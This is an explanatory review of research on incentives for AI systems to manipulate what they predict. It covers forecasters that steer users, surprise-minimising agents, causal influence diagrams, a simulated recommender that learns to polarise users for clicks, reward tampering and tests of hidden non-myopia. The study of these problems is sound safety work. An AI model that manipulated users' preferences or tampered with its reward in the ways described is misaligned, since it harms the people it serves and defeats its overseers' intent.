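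The forecaster can still influence which response people choose. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example in which option A gives the user a 50 percent chance of the outcome she wants and option B gives her 25 percent. If the forecaster reports both chances accurately, she picks A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it instead reports 20 percent for A, she picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56. The false forecast for A goes undetected because she never tries A.

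Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. If the user picks an option that is easier to predict, both scores rise and the difference stays the same, so neither forecaster gains by steering the user toward it. Hudson proves that the user ends up with her best option when both forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

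Hudson also tested this on small neural networks with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training them on how their forecasts affected the user's choice. Networks trained without the zero-sum score became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate about actions overall. The user's benefit stopped growing with these networks but kept rising with those trained on the zero-sum score. For yes-or-no events, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead adds audits to the model and constructs a class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

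### The dark room

Forecasters can simplify the world only by influencing the people who read their forecasts. An agent that can move around has an easier option, because it can go somewhere simple. The *surprise* of an observation is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model assigned to it, so an observation given probability 1 has zero surprise. According to the free-energy principle, a theory of brain function due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, organisms perceive and act in ways that keep their surprise low. (Free energy is an upper bound on surprise.) Critics object that such an organism should find a dark, quiet room and never leave.

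Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate the objection in a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that an organism minimizes surprise relative to its own model, so a dark room can surprise it despite having little variety. Evolution has given most animals models in which they eat, drink and move around, so they find a dark room very surprising. Some cave animals have different models and do stay in the dark.

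Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a 1 percent chance in any hour and gives eleven outdoor scenes 9 percent each. An hour in the dark then has a surprise of 4.6 (using natural logarithms) and an hour outside has 2.4, so the animal does better outside. But if its model only records how often it has seen each scene, then after 99 dark hours out of 100, another dark hour has a surprise of just 0.01, and the animal should stay where it is. The reply therefore depends on the animal keeping its expectations however long it spends in the dark.

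The information theorist Christopher Thornton similarly argues that if an agent's probabilities are just the frequencies of its own sensations, it should shut out all sensation. If its expectations can be anything, he says, the theory that agents minimize surprise fits any behavior. He imagines four camera robots, all built to minimize surprise, that notice a pink blob at a football match. One crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper image, one does nothing, one wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and one recognizes an elephant and flees. Friston answers that natural selection or a designer will pick the model that suits the environment. The philosopher Andy Clark doubts that this accounts for every important feature of a mind. The exchange implies that the prior expectations of such an agent have to contain most of what its designer wants it to do.

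In 2020, Sun and Firestone argued that the standard answers risk making the theory untestable. Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimizing surprise over a long period should seek information now to avoid surprises later. That would get it out of the dark room, although they concede that the approach may not explain the details of why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. The argument also doesn't show that the agent will leave its surroundings as they are, because exploring can help it find better ways to simplify them.

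### Agents trained to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned surprise minimization into a reinforcement learning method. The reward at each step is

r(sₜ) = log pₜ₋₁(sₜ)

where sₜ is the current state and pₜ₋₁ is a probability distribution fitted to the states seen so far in the same episode. The more familiar a state is, the higher its reward. For example, if a square on a Tetris board has been empty 90 percent of the time, finding it empty adds −0.1 to the reward and finding it filled adds −2.3. The agent also observes the current parameters of the distribution, so it can learn to choose actions that will make later states more familiar.

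This agent is close to the frequency-counting agent in Thornton's objection, and it is explicitly rewarded for ADS, since it gets more reward by making its inputs predictable. Yet it learned some impressive behavior. In Tetris, where new blocks keep arriving and disrupting the board, it learned to clear rows and survive about as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for dying. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents that sought novelty did badly on the same tasks. They kept stacking blocks into new patterns and jumped off the cliff.

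Berseth and colleagues attribute these results to the environments being *unstable*, meaning that surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing. They measured instability by comparing the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the states that different agents visited. In Tetris, SMiRL's entropy was 11.9 below that of random play, while a novelty seeker's was only 1.5 above it, so agents could reduce variety much more than they could increase it. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL's entropy was 2.9 below that of random play and the novelty seeker's was 17.2 above it. Where little happens unless the agent causes it, SMiRL can get a good reward by doing almost nothing.

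The behavior is useful in these games partly because they are unstable and partly because losing is unusual. A humanoid that falls or a Tetris board that fills up looks unlike what the agent has seen so far. Designers can influence what counts as unusual. When Berseth and colleagues initialized the distribution with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its Tetris blocks to imitate it. The picture served as a simple form of Friston's prior expectations.

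An agent trained with SMiRL can also accept more surprise at first in exchange for less later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed every episode. It did not find the room with SMiRL alone, but with an added bonus for exploration it learned to search for the doors, even though this meant more surprise early on. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a SMiRL reward to the usual reward in an energy-control simulation, and energy use became more consistent. In a real building the energy users would be people, and making the environment more predictable could mean making their habits more regular.

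### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

Later methods try to avoid the dark room problem by rewarding surprise as well. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) makes two policies compete. The first looks for situations that will surprise the second, and the second then tries to reduce its own surprise. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a single network toward both goals, which avoids the difficulty of training competing policies.

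*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) describes an agent that learns from its own results whether to seek or avoid surprise. Before each episode, a simple learning rule selects whether to reward or penalize surprise. It favors whichever option has moved the entropy of the agent's states further, up or down, from that of a random agent. In a static maze, an agent that only avoided surprise learned to stand in place, while one that only sought surprise found the exit. On a map full of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-avoiding agent caught them, because caught butterflies stop moving, and the surprise-seeking agent kept away from them. The adaptive agent found the exit in the maze and, on a large map, caught more than half the butterflies.

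On a small map, the agent learned to avoid the butterflies instead. A random agent there catches most of them by accident, so seeking surprise changed the entropy about as much as avoiding surprise did. The rule measures how much control the agent has over its surroundings, and more control doesn't necessarily mean the agent does what people want. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, for instance, a random agent and one trained on the game's score had similar entropy, so control over entropy was a poor indicator of how well an agent played.

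### What turns prediction into simplification

A system that aims to predict well gains by simplifying its surroundings if its outputs can affect them and its score depends on how predictable they are as well as on how much it knows about them. Whether it learns to do this depends on whether training rewards it for that effect. Prior expectations or a separate task reward can make the simplest state bad for the system, as hunger makes a dark room bad for an animal that stays in it.

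Plain click accuracy on the news site meets the first two conditions, since it rises when general readers leave. The site could instead reward its recommender for its lead in accuracy over a rival model that predicts the same visits from the same information. Losing general readers would then help both models equally, so the lead would not change. But if the rival were worse at predicting sports fans, the recommender would again gain by filling the front page with sport, because its lead would be largest among those readers.

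## How can the incentive be read off a system's design?

Identifying the news site's incentive to drive readers away required figures on how predictable each group was, which designers rarely have before a system runs. A *causal influence diagram* records only which parts of a situation can affect which others, but this is sometimes enough to rule out an incentive.

Decision analysts first drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a machine learning system would do if it became good at its objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language model agents draw influence diagrams of their own tasks and revise them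 as they work.

### Nodes and arrows

A square *decision node* stands for what the system chooses, and a diamond *utility node* stands for the reward it tries to maximize. Round nodes stand for other relevant variables, such as a reader's opinions. An arrow into a round node or a diamond means that the node it starts from can affect the node it points to. An arrow into a square means that the system can use the starting node's value when it chooses. The arrows may not form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate node for each time step.

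Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out any direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one.

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender that uses a model of the user's original opinions to choose posts that will get clicks. The posts may then change those opinions, and the user's clicks depend on both the posts and the changed opinions. The designers want the recommender to suit the user's interests, but not to polarize the user to make clicks more predictable.

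### The instrumental control incentive

Suppose a system makes its best decision, and then imagine that a single variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the decision's other effects stay as they are. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over X if this would change its expected reward:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward, and the inequality has to hold for every optimal policy.

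A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a site that suggests five posts in turn to a user who leaves as soon as she declines one. She has a 50 percent chance of clicking on any cat post. She has a 40 percent chance of clicking on a first panda post, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later one. Five cat posts earn 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts earn 2, so the best decision is to show pandas. If the site still showed panda posts but the user had the opinion of pandas that she would have had after cat posts, and her chance of clicking stayed at 40 percent throughout, the expected total would fall to 0.66. The site therefore has an instrumental control incentive over her opinion of pandas.

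If reading about pandas raised her later chance of clicking only to 41 percent, the site would do best to show cats. Her opinion of pandas would then not matter, so the incentive would be gone even though the diagram is the same.

The definition requires a difference in reward, which can be an increase or a decrease. A recommender therefore also has an incentive over its readers' tastes if it buries a series on housing to keep those tastes from changing.

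Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that one can tell from the diagram alone whether such an incentive is possible. A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because without it, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the reward, so replacing X with its value under another decision does not change the reward. They also show how to choose numbers for any diagram with such a path so that the incentive exists.

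In the recommender example, the test picks out the clicks and the user's influenced opinions, but not her original opinions. The recommender would gain if it could choose those, but they formed before it acted. An earlier definition did count such cases. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this definition gives a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it has no way to do so.

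The theorem covers only one decision, but most recommenders make many. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) handles this by assuming a fixed policy for later steps, which turns the later decisions into ordinary nodes.

### Following the paths through a recommender

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies the test to a recommender that uses reinforcement learning. At step t, the system receives a recorded state Sₜ, such as the user's recent clicks in each category, and makes a recommendation Aₜ. The user's response becomes part of the next state, Sₜ₊₁, and the reward Rₜ depends on how the recorded state has changed.

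The record omits some things that affect the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each seen the same three articles on student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another node for the user's interests, Iₜ, which the recommender never observes. One arrow runs from Iₜ to Sₜ₊₁, because interests affect clicks. Another runs from Aₜ to Iₜ₊₁, because what people read can change their interests.

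The recommendation A₁ can then lead to reward in several ways:

| Path | What happens along it |
|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ → R₁ | The user clicks on the post. |
| A₁ → S₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₂ | The user's response helps the recommender choose a better second post. |
| A₁ → I₂ → S₃ → R₂ | The post changes the user's interests, which makes a click on the second post more likely. |

Kasirzadeh and Evans consider a path safe if it passes only through recorded states, since designers want the recommender to show posts that people click on, and learning from the user's response is an ordinary part of its job. The path through I₂ is worrying because it meets the condition for an instrumental control incentive over the user's interests. Interests persist, so a change in I₂ can carry over to I₃, I₄ and beyond, and a single post can affect rewards many steps later. No path through the user's interests reaches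 R₁, because a change caused by the first post can affect only her response to later ones.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions to get more engagement in the long run. They define two versions:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some step. This means that it can affect them and that doing so would raise its expected reward.
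- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy recommends something different from what a comparison policy would. The comparison policy is the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect later preferences.

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, "learnable" means roughly that the incentive is present. The definition doesn't cover whether any particular training method would find the behavior, although the word suggests that one would. "Exploits" is closer to pursuing the incentive, since it describes what the trained recommender does.

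The comparison policy is useful because it distinguishes a recommender that happens to change its users from one whose choices depend on being able to change them. It is less useful for showing that the recommender gains by changing them. Suppose right-wing posts put some users off the site's other content, and the recommender learns to avoid those posts for that reason. Its policy differs from the comparison policy, so it counts as exploiting user tampering under this definition, even though it has learned to avoid changing its users. A difference between the policies may also be due to chance, since two runs of the same training can differ.

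A related test by Kenton and colleagues involves changing how a system's actions affect the world and checking whether the system adapts in a way consistent with maximizing its objective. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest using this test to detect intent. If a system keeps adapting to maintain or increase its influence on a person, that influence is probably not an accident.

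### Tampering with the user is not tampering with the reward

Stuart Russell has hypothesized that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If they do, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) would count it as *reward tampering*, meaning interference with the process that produces the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, and the disagreement matters because remedies for reward tampering may not work on recommenders.

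Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate reward tampering with a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area. One switch sets the reward for diamonds and another sets the reward for rocks, each to +1 or −1. The switches start at the wrong settings, which reward rocks, and are corrected if the agent visits the user. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives sets both switches to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

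A recommender's reward rule has no such switches. It gives a point for a click, and the recommender does not change it. The user is part of the environment, and her interests help determine which state follows a recommendation. In reinforcement learning, these changes of state are called transitions, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering a form of *transition tampering*. The intended target also differs. In the grid world, the goal is still diamonds whatever the agent does, but a user's interests have no fixed correct value because the recommendations change them.

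Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that three remedies for reward tampering fail to carry over:

- An agent can judge its plans by its current reward function while anticipating that a different function would change its later behavior. Its only incentive over the function is then to preserve it. In the grid world this has a drawback, because the agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.
- An agent can treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. This agent visits the user as soon as it can.
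- An agent can use the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy.

All three assume that the hidden facts about the reward carry no information about how the world will change, so the diagram has no arrow from those facts to later states. For a recommender, the hidden facts are the user's interests, and the diagram does have an arrow from them to later states because interests determine clicks. Designers could remove the arrow by keeping clicks out of the record, but then the recommender could not learn which recommendations succeed.

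A fourth remedy, which does not need this assumption, is to have the agent plan as if its current reward function would stay in force. The agent then has no reason to protect or change the function, and in the grid world it collects diamonds as intended. For a recommender, this would mean rewarding the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this approach promising in theory but unsolved in practice.

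### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a recommender in a simulation where tampering would pay. In each episode it made 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each click earned one point, and a discount factor of 0.999 gave later clicks almost full weight. The recommender saw how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on, but not which of five types of user it was serving. The types began with these chances of clicking:

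| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Showing left-wing or right-wing users a post from the opposing side made them more partisan. It multiplied their chance of clicking on posts from their own side by a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a maximum of 75 percent. The centrist's preferences did not change.

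To see why tampering can increase clicks, suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the recommender already knows that the user is strongly left-wing. Thirty left-wing posts get 12 clicks on average. Replacing one with a right-wing post loses 0.3 of a click on average but adds 0.04 to each left-wing post that follows, so the total rises if at least eight follow. Seven right-wing posts bring the user to the 75 percent maximum. Those seven get 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23 posts get 17.25, for a total of about 18.

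The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much future reward each action will bring in each state. Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. For roughly the first quarter of an episode, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half, by which time they had become more left-wing, it showed them mostly left-wing posts. It treated right-wing users the same way, with the sides reversed.

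With the centrist, whom it could not polarize, the recommender's choices stayed close to the user's original preferences. This makes it unlikely that it simply showed opposing posts to everyone. The same sequence of profiling, polarizing and satisfying appeared with four types of user that were not in the training data, including a far-left user who clicked on half of all left-wing posts and 5 percent of the others. Repeated training runs led to much the same policy.

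### How much the simulation shows

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization effect into the simulation's rules. They based it on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. But they went further than that finding by assuming that each opposing post makes people click more on their own side's posts. The simulated users also never got annoyed and left. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they greatly simplified polarization to test whether a recommender would use such an effect if it existed.

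The choice of algorithm also makes the experiment better evidence about which policy gets the most reward in the simulated world than about whether a commercial recommender would find that policy. The experiment used basic Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, whereas the deep version that industry uses might have settled on a good policy without tampering. The proof assumes that the learner sees everything relevant to what happens next, which is not strictly true when users' interests are hidden.

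Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a simple baseline modeled on a *multi-armed bandit*, a learner that finds out which of several options yields the most reward. The baseline recommended sources at random for the first third of the episode, then stuck with whichever had the highest average reward so far. Its total reward was similar to the recommender's. They find this troubling because the recommender kept learning to polarize users even though a policy that made no deliberate attempt to do so was nearly as good.

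But the baseline also accidentally polarized users. About three of its first ten recommendations to a left-wing user would come from the right. With a factor of 1.1, those three would raise a strong left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40 to about 55 percent before the baseline settled on a source. The baseline's total therefore includes some of the benefit of polarization, so comparing it with the trained recommender does not isolate the benefit of tampering.

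The comparison policy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's own definition would isolate it better, but that would require training the same recommender with a polarization factor of exactly 1, and they report no such run. Their conclusion is still plausible. If opposing posts had no later effect, a recommender that had identified a strong left-wing user would lose 0.3 of a click with every right-wing post and would gain nothing by showing so many.

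### What a diagram cannot show

A path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, while the absence of a path rules it out. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state this limit explicitly, but later authors are less careful. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, write that an instrumental control incentive "exists" when there is a path. In the panda example, there is a path whether reading the first post raises later clicks to 100 percent or to 41 percent, but the incentive exists only in the first case. For the same reason, a diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is or which of two is stronger.

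The absence of a path rules out the incentive only if the diagram is right. Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a naive diagram that shows no path through the user's interests, but only because it has no node for them and the arrows between recommendations and recorded states already include any such effect. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that a single arrow can always replace a chain of nodes, so the number of nodes depends on how much detail one chooses to show. Carroll and colleagues add that it may be hard to cleanly separate a person's preferences, her beliefs and the AI system she uses.

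A system may still influence a variable even when it has no incentive to do so. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game that pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who owns a flashy, expensive sword. The new player loses, overrates the sword and buys one. Designers could remove the game's incentive to change how players rank the swords. But a match also changes what players know about the game, and if their knowledge and rankings are correlated, the system can learn to behave as though it were manipulating the rankings. *Agent Incentives* agrees that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced. It adds the word "instrumental" to make the term "instrumental control incentive", which distinguishes control as a means to reward from control as a side effect.

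A diagram of a system's design does not show whether the system will pursue an incentive. Carroll and colleagues note, for instance, that training may settle on a local optimum. The diagram's utility node represents what training rewards, but the trained system may aim at something else, or at nothing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that what it means for an agent to have an intention is "up for negotiation".

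A system can also manipulate people even when its diagram shows no incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues give the example of language models that learn manipulative behavior by imitating text from the internet. The cause is the training data, so a diagram of the model's objective would not reveal it.

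## Does myopic training hide the incentive?

When a recommender is trained with a discount factor of 0, tomorrow's reward is not part of its objective, so its diagram has no path from today's recommendation to tomorrow's reward. By the test in the previous section, it has no instrumental control incentive over tomorrow's readers. But the diagram shows only the stated objective, and training can favor behavior that this objective does not reward. Krueger and colleagues built two small environments to find out when this happens.

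The environments are called *unit tests*, after the short checks that programmers run on single pieces of software. In each one, a learner can raise its later scores by giving up some of its current score. It passes if it keeps maximizing the current score, even though this lowers its total score. The tests compare training methods, so a failure means that a method can teach a learner to shape its future data even when the designers meant the learner to be myopic.

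*How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three kinds of myopia. A model may look only a short way ahead when it makes a prediction, value only near-term results, or ignore the consequences of its own decisions ("consequence-blindness"). The unit tests check whether training a learner only on immediate results also makes it consequence-blind.

### A guess that removes later noise

The supervised test asks a learner to predict two numbers at every step. The learner gets no inputs, so it can only learn one guess for each number. Both numbers come from normal distributions with a mean of 0, so the best guess for each is 0. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly 0.

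The loss is the squared error. A guess of 0 for the second number has an expected loss of 1, and a guess just above 0.5 has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. With σ² = 1, the higher guess adds 0.25 to the loss now and removes 1 from the loss at the next step:

| Guess for the second number | Expected loss on the second number | Expected loss on the first number | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
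| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The higher guess does better whenever σ² is more than 0.25. The broker faced the same trade-off when an optimistic forecast calmed the market, but here the calming effect comes one step later.

The plain learner trains by stochastic gradient descent, which moves each guess a little toward the number that came up. The second number averages 0 whatever the learner guesses, so training pulls the guess toward 0. The updates don't take into account the later fall in the first number's variance. Consistent with this, Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained this way passed the test.

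### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the reinforcement learning test, the agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot see:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
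| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current step, and it always costs 1 in the next. Suppose the agent defects with probability q at every step. It gets 1 point whenever its previous action was to cooperate, pays 0.5 whenever it cooperates now, and pays a fixed 0.5 every step. Its average reward is therefore

(1 − q) − 0.5 × (1 − q) − 0.5 = −q/2

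An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating is worthwhile for any agent with a discount factor above 0.5, because the point it gains at the next step outweighs the half point it gives up. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, which is what the designers want in this test, because cooperating means investing in a better future state.

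Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 and trained agents with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. The agent's policy is a single adjustable number that sets q. At any given q, the agent draws each action independently of the previous one, so the previous action is equally good on average whether the agent now defects or cooperates. Defecting therefore earns 0.5 more on average, and training pushes the agent toward it. The plain REINFORCE agents almost always learned to defect.

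The researchers also tried versions of the game in which cooperating leaves the immediate reward unchanged or increases it. The version in the table gives the clearest evidence of a failure, because an agent that mostly cooperates there is giving up immediate reward, so it cannot simply be indifferent between the actions.

### Adding an outer loop

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains many learners in parallel and adjusts settings such as the learning rate during training. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners by score. It replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, then makes small random changes to every learner's settings. This selection is an outer loop around each learner's ordinary training, which is the inner loop.

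Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to both unit tests and ranked learners by their score on the last step of each interval. They left the loss, the rewards and the discount factor of 0 unchanged. Many learners then failed the tests. Their guesses for the second number rose above 0.5 in the supervised test, and they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Failures were more common with larger populations (sizes ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners) and shorter intervals.

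A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner for the outer loop to copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the random starting values make about one learner in 600 defect 5 percent of the time or less. A population of 1,000 will usually contain such a learner, but a population of 10 rarely will. Ordinary training is also slow to change these learners. REINFORCE's average update toward defecting is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the learner's probability of defecting, so it is about a fifth as large at q = 0.05 as at q = 0.5. With a short interval, the outer loop can copy a learner that rarely defects many times before the inner loop has trained it to defect.

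Population-based training gives the outer loop unusual power because it copies the learners' parameters many times during a single run. A search that only tries different settings and restarts training each time could favor cooperation only indirectly, for example by choosing a learning rate so low that cooperators barely change. The unit tests do not show that such a search would produce the same failures. Product testing that keeps the best-scoring version of a live recommender is closer to population-based training, because it selects among trained models.

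### How selection can reward cooperation

When the outer loop ranks learners every 10 steps, a learner's score on the tenth step depends on what it did on the ninth. A learner that cooperates throughout therefore benefits from its own earlier cooperation before it is ranked. The outer loop acts on a longer time scale than the inner loop, which is still myopic.

To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE optimizer, which adjusted the agent's policy to increase its total reward over the last T steps. If the action before the interval is fixed, an agent that cooperates for all T steps gives up T/2 in reward compared with one that always defects, but gains T − 1. The net gain is T/2 − 1, which is −0.5 when T = 1, zero when T = 2 and 4 when T = 10. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. An outer loop can therefore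 reveal the incentive without copying any learners, if it optimizes reward over a long enough period.

Population-based training also produced cooperation at an interval of a single step, so a longer time scale can't be the reason. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's policy and its state. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the last step too, so its reward is usually 0, while a habitual defector usually gets −0.5. The outer loop tends to favor cooperators because it compares total rewards, without separating the reward for a learner's current action from the reward due to its previous one.

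They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one of them, here called A, switches to defecting. The learners follow fixed rules and have no inner loop. After each step, the outer loop copies the best learner over the worst. The table follows the example a few steps further than the original does:

| Step | A | B | C, D and E | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 0.5 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | A over B |
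| 2 | Defects: −0.5 | Defects: 0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | B over A (no change) |
| 3 | Defects: −0.5 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | C over A |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | C over A (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | C over B |
| 6 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperates: −1 | Cooperate: 0 | C over B (no change) |

Defecting benefits A for one step, long enough for the outer loop to copy the defection once. A then plays against its own defection and falls to the bottom of the ranking. The same happens to B one step later. Defection never reaches more than two of the five learners, and it is gone by step 6.

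### Q-learning fails without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues tested the correlation explanation without an outer loop, using Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their simulated recommender. With a discount factor of 0 and no visible state, the agent in the prisoner's dilemma only had to track its average reward from defecting and its average reward from cooperating. It chose whichever action had the higher average, except on a tenth of steps, when it chose at random.

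If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly gets two of the four rewards in the table: 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. This can make cooperating look as good as defecting.

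However, the agent cannot settle on cooperating. While it cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 0.5 and raise its estimate for defecting. When that estimate exceeds its estimate for cooperating, the agent starts to defect. It then repeatedly earns −0.5, which soon lowers the estimate for defecting, and the agent goes back to cooperating. The two estimates stay close, and the agent cooperates most of the time.

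This happened in 10 of 30 runs. In five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agents in the three failures cooperated on about 80 to 90 percent of steps, and their estimates for cooperating and defecting were both near −0.07. In the runs that passed, the agents defected except when choosing at random, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The main runs lasted 3,000 steps. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, although Krueger and colleagues have not proved that it would last forever.

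The failures also depended on how the experiment was set up. The researchers set the action before the first step to "cooperate", which would otherwise happen only half the time, and gave the agent an invented memory of defecting after a defection and receiving a reward of −0.5. Without this kind of setup, every agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that myopic Q-learning can fail, but 10 in 30 is not an estimate of how often it would fail in ordinary use.

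### Independent theory for the Q-learning result

Economists have studied much the same behavior because they worry that pricing algorithms will learn to keep prices high. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyzes two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma with no memory of earlier rounds. Each player has two dollars and can put them into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the players divide it equally. When g = 4/3, the rewards match those in the unit test apart from a change of scale.

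They approximate the learning process by smooth equations and assume that both learners start with the same estimates. The learners can always end up defecting. If they choose at random on less than a certain share of steps, some starting estimates instead lead to a state where the two actions have equal estimated value and the learners mostly cooperate. That share is

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The formula gives about 0.29 for g = 4/3, and Krueger and colleagues used 0.1. The dependence on starting estimates fits their finding that the agent needed a suitable first state and memory.

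The equations also give numbers close to those in the unit test. With g = 4/3 and random choices on a tenth of steps, they give about −0.05 for both estimates on the unit test's scale and cooperation on about 89 percent of steps. Banchio and Mantegazza model two learners with a constant learning rate, while the unit test has one learner that plays against its own last action and averages all its past rewards. Despite these differences, the match suggests that the failures came from the mechanism Krueger and colleagues describe and not from a quirk of their code.

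The discount factor does not appear in the formula for the threshold, so setting it to 0 does not prevent this kind of cooperation. The payoff from joint cooperation does matter. With random choices on a tenth of steps, the cooperative state exists only if g is above about 1.1. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) summarizes earlier work that also finds that Q-learning without memory always has an equilibrium of constant defection and, depending on exploration and payoffs, may have another where the two values are equal.

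Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the problem to uneven learning. While a learner is cooperating, it rarely updates its estimate of the value of defecting, and vice versa, so an outdated estimate can last a long time. They prove that algorithms avoid this problem if they update every action's estimate at the same rate. This could fix the problem within the learner itself, but it requires some way to estimate what the action not taken would have earned.

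Other results clarify what the cooperating agents have learned. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learners whose rewards depend directly on their own policy. One example is Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money if it expects a person to take only that box. Adding 1 to each of the unit test's rewards and multiplying by 10 gives exactly the rewards in their version. They prove that a Q-learner that explores less and less, but never stops exploring, can converge only to a policy whose every action is the best one given that policy. In this problem, the only such policy is equivalent to always defecting.

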